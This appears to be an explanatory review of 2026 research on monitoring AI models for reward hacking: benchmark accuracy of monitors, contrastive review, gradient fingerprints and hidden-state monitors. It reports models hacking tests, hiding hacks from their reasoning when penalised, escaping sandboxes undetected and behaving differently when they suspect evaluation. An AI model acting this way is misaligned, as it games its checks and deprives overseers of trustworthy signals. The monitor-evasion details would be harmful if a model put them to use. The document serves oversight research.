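*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacked and honest work into one benchmark. It tested six inexpensive models as monitors, without special training, on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Each monitor gave a probability from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as a flag. The two columns on the right compare MALT and TRACE, two datasets of long sessions in which a model uses software tools, with the other four.

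| Monitor | Accuracy | False alarms on honest work | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.7% | 9.4% | Not compared | Not compared |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
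| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

When about half the transcripts contained hacks, the top two monitors caught roughly nine in ten of the hacks. But where hacking is rare, most of the alarms from such a monitor would be false. Suppose 0.7% of 10,000 runs contain a hack, the rate METR found for o3 on ordinary software tasks. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and flags 2.2% of honest runs would raise 63 correct alarms and about 218 false ones.

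The four strongest monitors that completed every test were at least 98% accurate at judging whether a model had altered the code that calculates its reward. They did worst on hacks that interfere with the test environment, such as raising a time limit instead of making slow code faster, with accuracy of 54% to 72% on at most 43 examples. On the long tool-use sessions, the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. Quan and colleagues can't say whether length is the reason, because those datasets also differ in tasks, formats and labels.

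The written reasoning helped the monitors less than one might expect. When Qwen 3.5 Flash was given everything, it had a 98% chance of rating a random hack as more suspicious than a random piece of honest work. That chance fell to 65% when it was given only the reasoning, but only to 95% when it was given everything except the reasoning. A smaller Qwen model did better without the reasoning. In these datasets, most of the evidence was apparently in what the monitored model did.

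A developer can't assume that a monitor trained on known hacks will recognise a kind of hack its examples did not include. Quan and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved the model's performance in five of the six tests but made it much worse in the other.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may still miss cases.

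### Reading several transcripts together

A hack may be easier to recognise next to honest work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They used TRACE, their benchmark of 517 synthetic programming sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions and three software engineers reviewed them. Monitors read the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

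GPT-5.2 did best, with F1 scores of 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups of sessions. F1 accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time it flagged a single session but missed most of the hacks. Its F1 score rose by 34 points when it read ten sessions together.

The low scores on single sessions may be partly due to the instructions or the scoring. In the RH-Detect study, cheaper models read one transcript at a time and judged 76% to 83% of them correctly. More than half of those transcripts came from TRACE.

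Monitors were better at naming the type of hack when it involved a visible change to the tests than when it depended on context, such as a model using information it should not have had. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the monitors' explanations and found three common reasons for missed hacks:

- The user in the session had accepted the work, so the monitor treated it as legitimate.
- The model had been open about its shortcut, and the monitor took this as a sign of good faith.
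- The monitor recognised that the solution was poor but put it down to bad engineering.

The second reason is a concern because o3 was often open about its hacks too.

Comparison also depends on having honest work to compare with. The monitors identified hacks better when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was. On the task that o3 hacked in every run, a group of its attempts would contain no honest example. This kind of comparison should therefore help least with repeatable hacks, unless the tester adds honest solutions from another source.

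### Gradient fingerprints

A transcript can look sound even when the model took a shortcut. In one experiment in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), each math problem included an ID number that contained the correct answer. A model could use that number and still write a plausible solution that never mentioned it.

Their method uses gradients. For a given text, a gradient shows how to adjust each of a model's weights to make that text more likely. The researchers expected hacked and honest responses to call for different adjustments, even when they read alike. The method works as follows:

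1. The researchers collect responses from the model and choose the five layers of its network in which its internal representation changes most.
2. They attach a small set of extra weights to those layers and calculate the gradient of each response with respect to them.
3. They compress each gradient into 1,024 numbers and scale them to a standard length. The result is the response's fingerprint.
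4. A standard clustering program divides the fingerprints into two groups.
5. A reader examines the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and judges whether they are hacks. The group with more honest responses becomes the honest group.
6. Every response gets a score that depends on its squared distances, d, from the two centres:

score = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest))

For example, a response at a squared distance of 0.2 from the centre of the hacking group and 0.9 from the centre of the other group scores 0.67, so it is more likely to be a hack.

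The method therefore needs only 32 judgements for each version of the model. In the experiments, a language model made these judgements without knowing what the shortcut was.

To find out which mathematics and programming responses were hacks, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as a hack if the model answered correctly with the correct hint but incorrectly with the wrong one. This is a consistency check, much like renaming the trains, since the hint should make no difference to the answer. A tester who suspects a hint can run this check directly, but fingerprints are more useful when nobody knows what to change.

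Their F1 scores were about 80% both in programming and on logic questions from a law school admission test. On the logic questions, the shortcut was guessing among the options. A transcript monitor scored about 10% in programming and 40% on the logic questions. The monitor was Qwen2.5, an older open model, and Wang and colleagues say a stronger one might do better.

The table compares fingerprints with simpler methods on the mathematics problems. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers, and the simple probe is a linear classifier applied to them.

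| Training step | Fingerprints | Hidden states, sorted into groups | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 65% | 49% |
| 10 | 76% | 66% | 49% |
| 15 | 67% | 61% | 49% |
| 20 | 16% | 20% | 52% |

The probe's poor result is surprising, because Tan and colleagues' classifiers also read a model's internal state and did well above chance, even on errors the model repeated every time. One weak probe is therefore not good evidence that simple probes can't detect hacks.

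Fingerprints failed at step 20 because by then 92% of the responses were hacks. The clustering program tends to make groups of similar size, so it split the hacks across groups. Wang and colleagues recommend using the method early in training, before most responses are hacks.

The sorting is also rough. In programming, only 55% to 59% of the responses in the honest group were honest, according to the replaced-hint test. The method could still help clean up training data. When the researchers continued training a partly hacked model on responses rated as honest based on their fingerprints, its mathematics accuracy without the shortcut rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. Training on randomly chosen responses gave 32.0%, and a model trained from the start without hints reached 48.4%.

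### A monitor built before the hacking begins

Wang and colleagues need a model that is already hacking, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built their monitor beforehand. They gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems with a flawed test system, along with instructions that described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. At first, the model exploited the flaws in 5 of 1,995 attempts. After reinforcement learning with that test system as the reward, their checker flagged 970 attempts.

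They built the monitor from the original model, without using any responses from the later one:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 pieces of reasoning with solutions. Roughly half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never discussed one.
2. The original model read these texts while the researchers recorded its hidden states at each token.
3. The researchers trained a small network to compress the hidden states up to each token into 128 numbers. It had to do this in a way that made the next set of 128 predictable.
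4. They also trained one of those numbers to rise in passages where the text adopted or carried out an exploit. The labels for these passages came from a language model and from rules that recognise exploit code.
5. They froze the monitor and connected it to the later model as it wrote. It flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7.

The examples of rejected exploits matter because a monitor trained without them might learn to react to any mention of cheating.

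Among 553 new responses, the monitor flagged all 278 hacked ones and 14 of the 275 others, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ten of those 14 contained passages about hacking. In one, the model decided to use an exploit but stopped before writing any code. The researchers call the threshold exploratory, so a threshold fixed in advance might not do as well on new responses.

The monitor detected hacks better than two simple probes that the researchers built from the same texts and the same model. One probe was a linear classifier, and the other used the average difference between hidden states in hacking and honest passages. But when the researchers used either the monitor or the linear classifier to penalise hacking during training, each kept hacking close to zero and led to similar performance on the task.

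This is strong evidence that a developer can prepare for a hack before it appears, but only for one model and three exploits the researchers knew about. The researchers used rules that look for those same three exploits to label responses as hacked, so we can't tell from the perfect detection rate how well the monitor would catch a new kind of exploit.

### Honest mistakes

Both methods look for signs that a model is taking a shortcut. If a model has learned that 450°F is the normal temperature for baking cakes, its reasoning about a recipe contains no plan to cheat. A transcript monitor with the same error will find nothing wrong. A monitor with the correct temperature could flag the mistake, but it would be checking the answer rather than detecting a shortcut. There is also no reason to expect a hacking detector to react to the model's internal state, because the model uses the false figure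 the same way it would use a true one.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. Monitoring can realistically catch mistakes that show in the record, such as a misread number or a test the model never ran, but a false belief that the model applies correctly is much harder to catch.

Internal signals can help a little with such beliefs if the tester looks for wrong answers instead of hacks, as Tan and colleagues did with their classifiers. But this requires examples with known answers, and contrast-consistent search could not reliably replace them.

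Some reward hacks, like honest mistakes, can occur without a plan to cheat. Wahi's contract reviewer could overlook missing tax clauses just by following instructions that a flawed score had shaped, so its reasoning need not show such a plan. These methods are therefore better suited to catching hacks in which the model uses a loophole while it works than errors that an earlier reward has turned into ordinary habits or beliefs.

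### Training against a monitor

A developer who can detect hacks will be tempted to penalise them in training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned that a model penalised for reasoning that reveals a hack may keep hacking but stop revealing it in its reasoning. The transcript then looks better, but the developer learns less from it. The same can happen when a consistency check is used in training.

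Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a similar result with internal signals. They first subtracted the monitor's penalty from the reward that the model earned for its responses. Hacking stayed close to zero in three runs of 720 steps, and the monitor still detected nearly all the known hacks when the researchers fed them through the trained model. They also tried training the model directly to produce a low monitor score. By step 720, the monitor no longer detected the same known hacks. A developer who saw only that the monitor flagged nothing could not tell whether the model had stopped hacking or the monitor had stopped working.

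Even a monitor that still works can mislead. In another experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the model's hidden states as it wrote, to lower the monitor's score. Detected hacking fell from 24 of 64 problems to none, and honest solutions that passed the tests rose from 12 to 14. But more problems went unanswered, and a language model that reviewed responses across a range of settings still found some with answers hard-coded for particular tests, which the original checker did not look for.

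### Less to read, and signs of suspicion

Transcript monitors also depend on models writing down enough of their work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report on AISI's tests of new models before release. It concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

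According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only do this for problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. In an AISI test, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

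AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. It escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, or about 16% of all runs. For earlier models, under 15% of attempts were undetected escapes. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

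A model may also recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't mean it behaved differently as a result, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI did find that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether somebody is monitoring them.

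Suppose a model hacks in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. Fifty test runs would have a 92% chance of exposing at least one hack if the model never suspected a test, but only about a 10% chance if it suspected a test in 96% of runs.

Asking more questions of the same kind would be a slow remedy, and comparing the answers would not help, because a model that behaves well throughout a test gives consistent answers. If the model writes in its reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, a monitor that reads the reasoning could detect this. Otherwise the evaluator needs evidence from real use, where a monitor has to find rare hacks among mostly honest work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.
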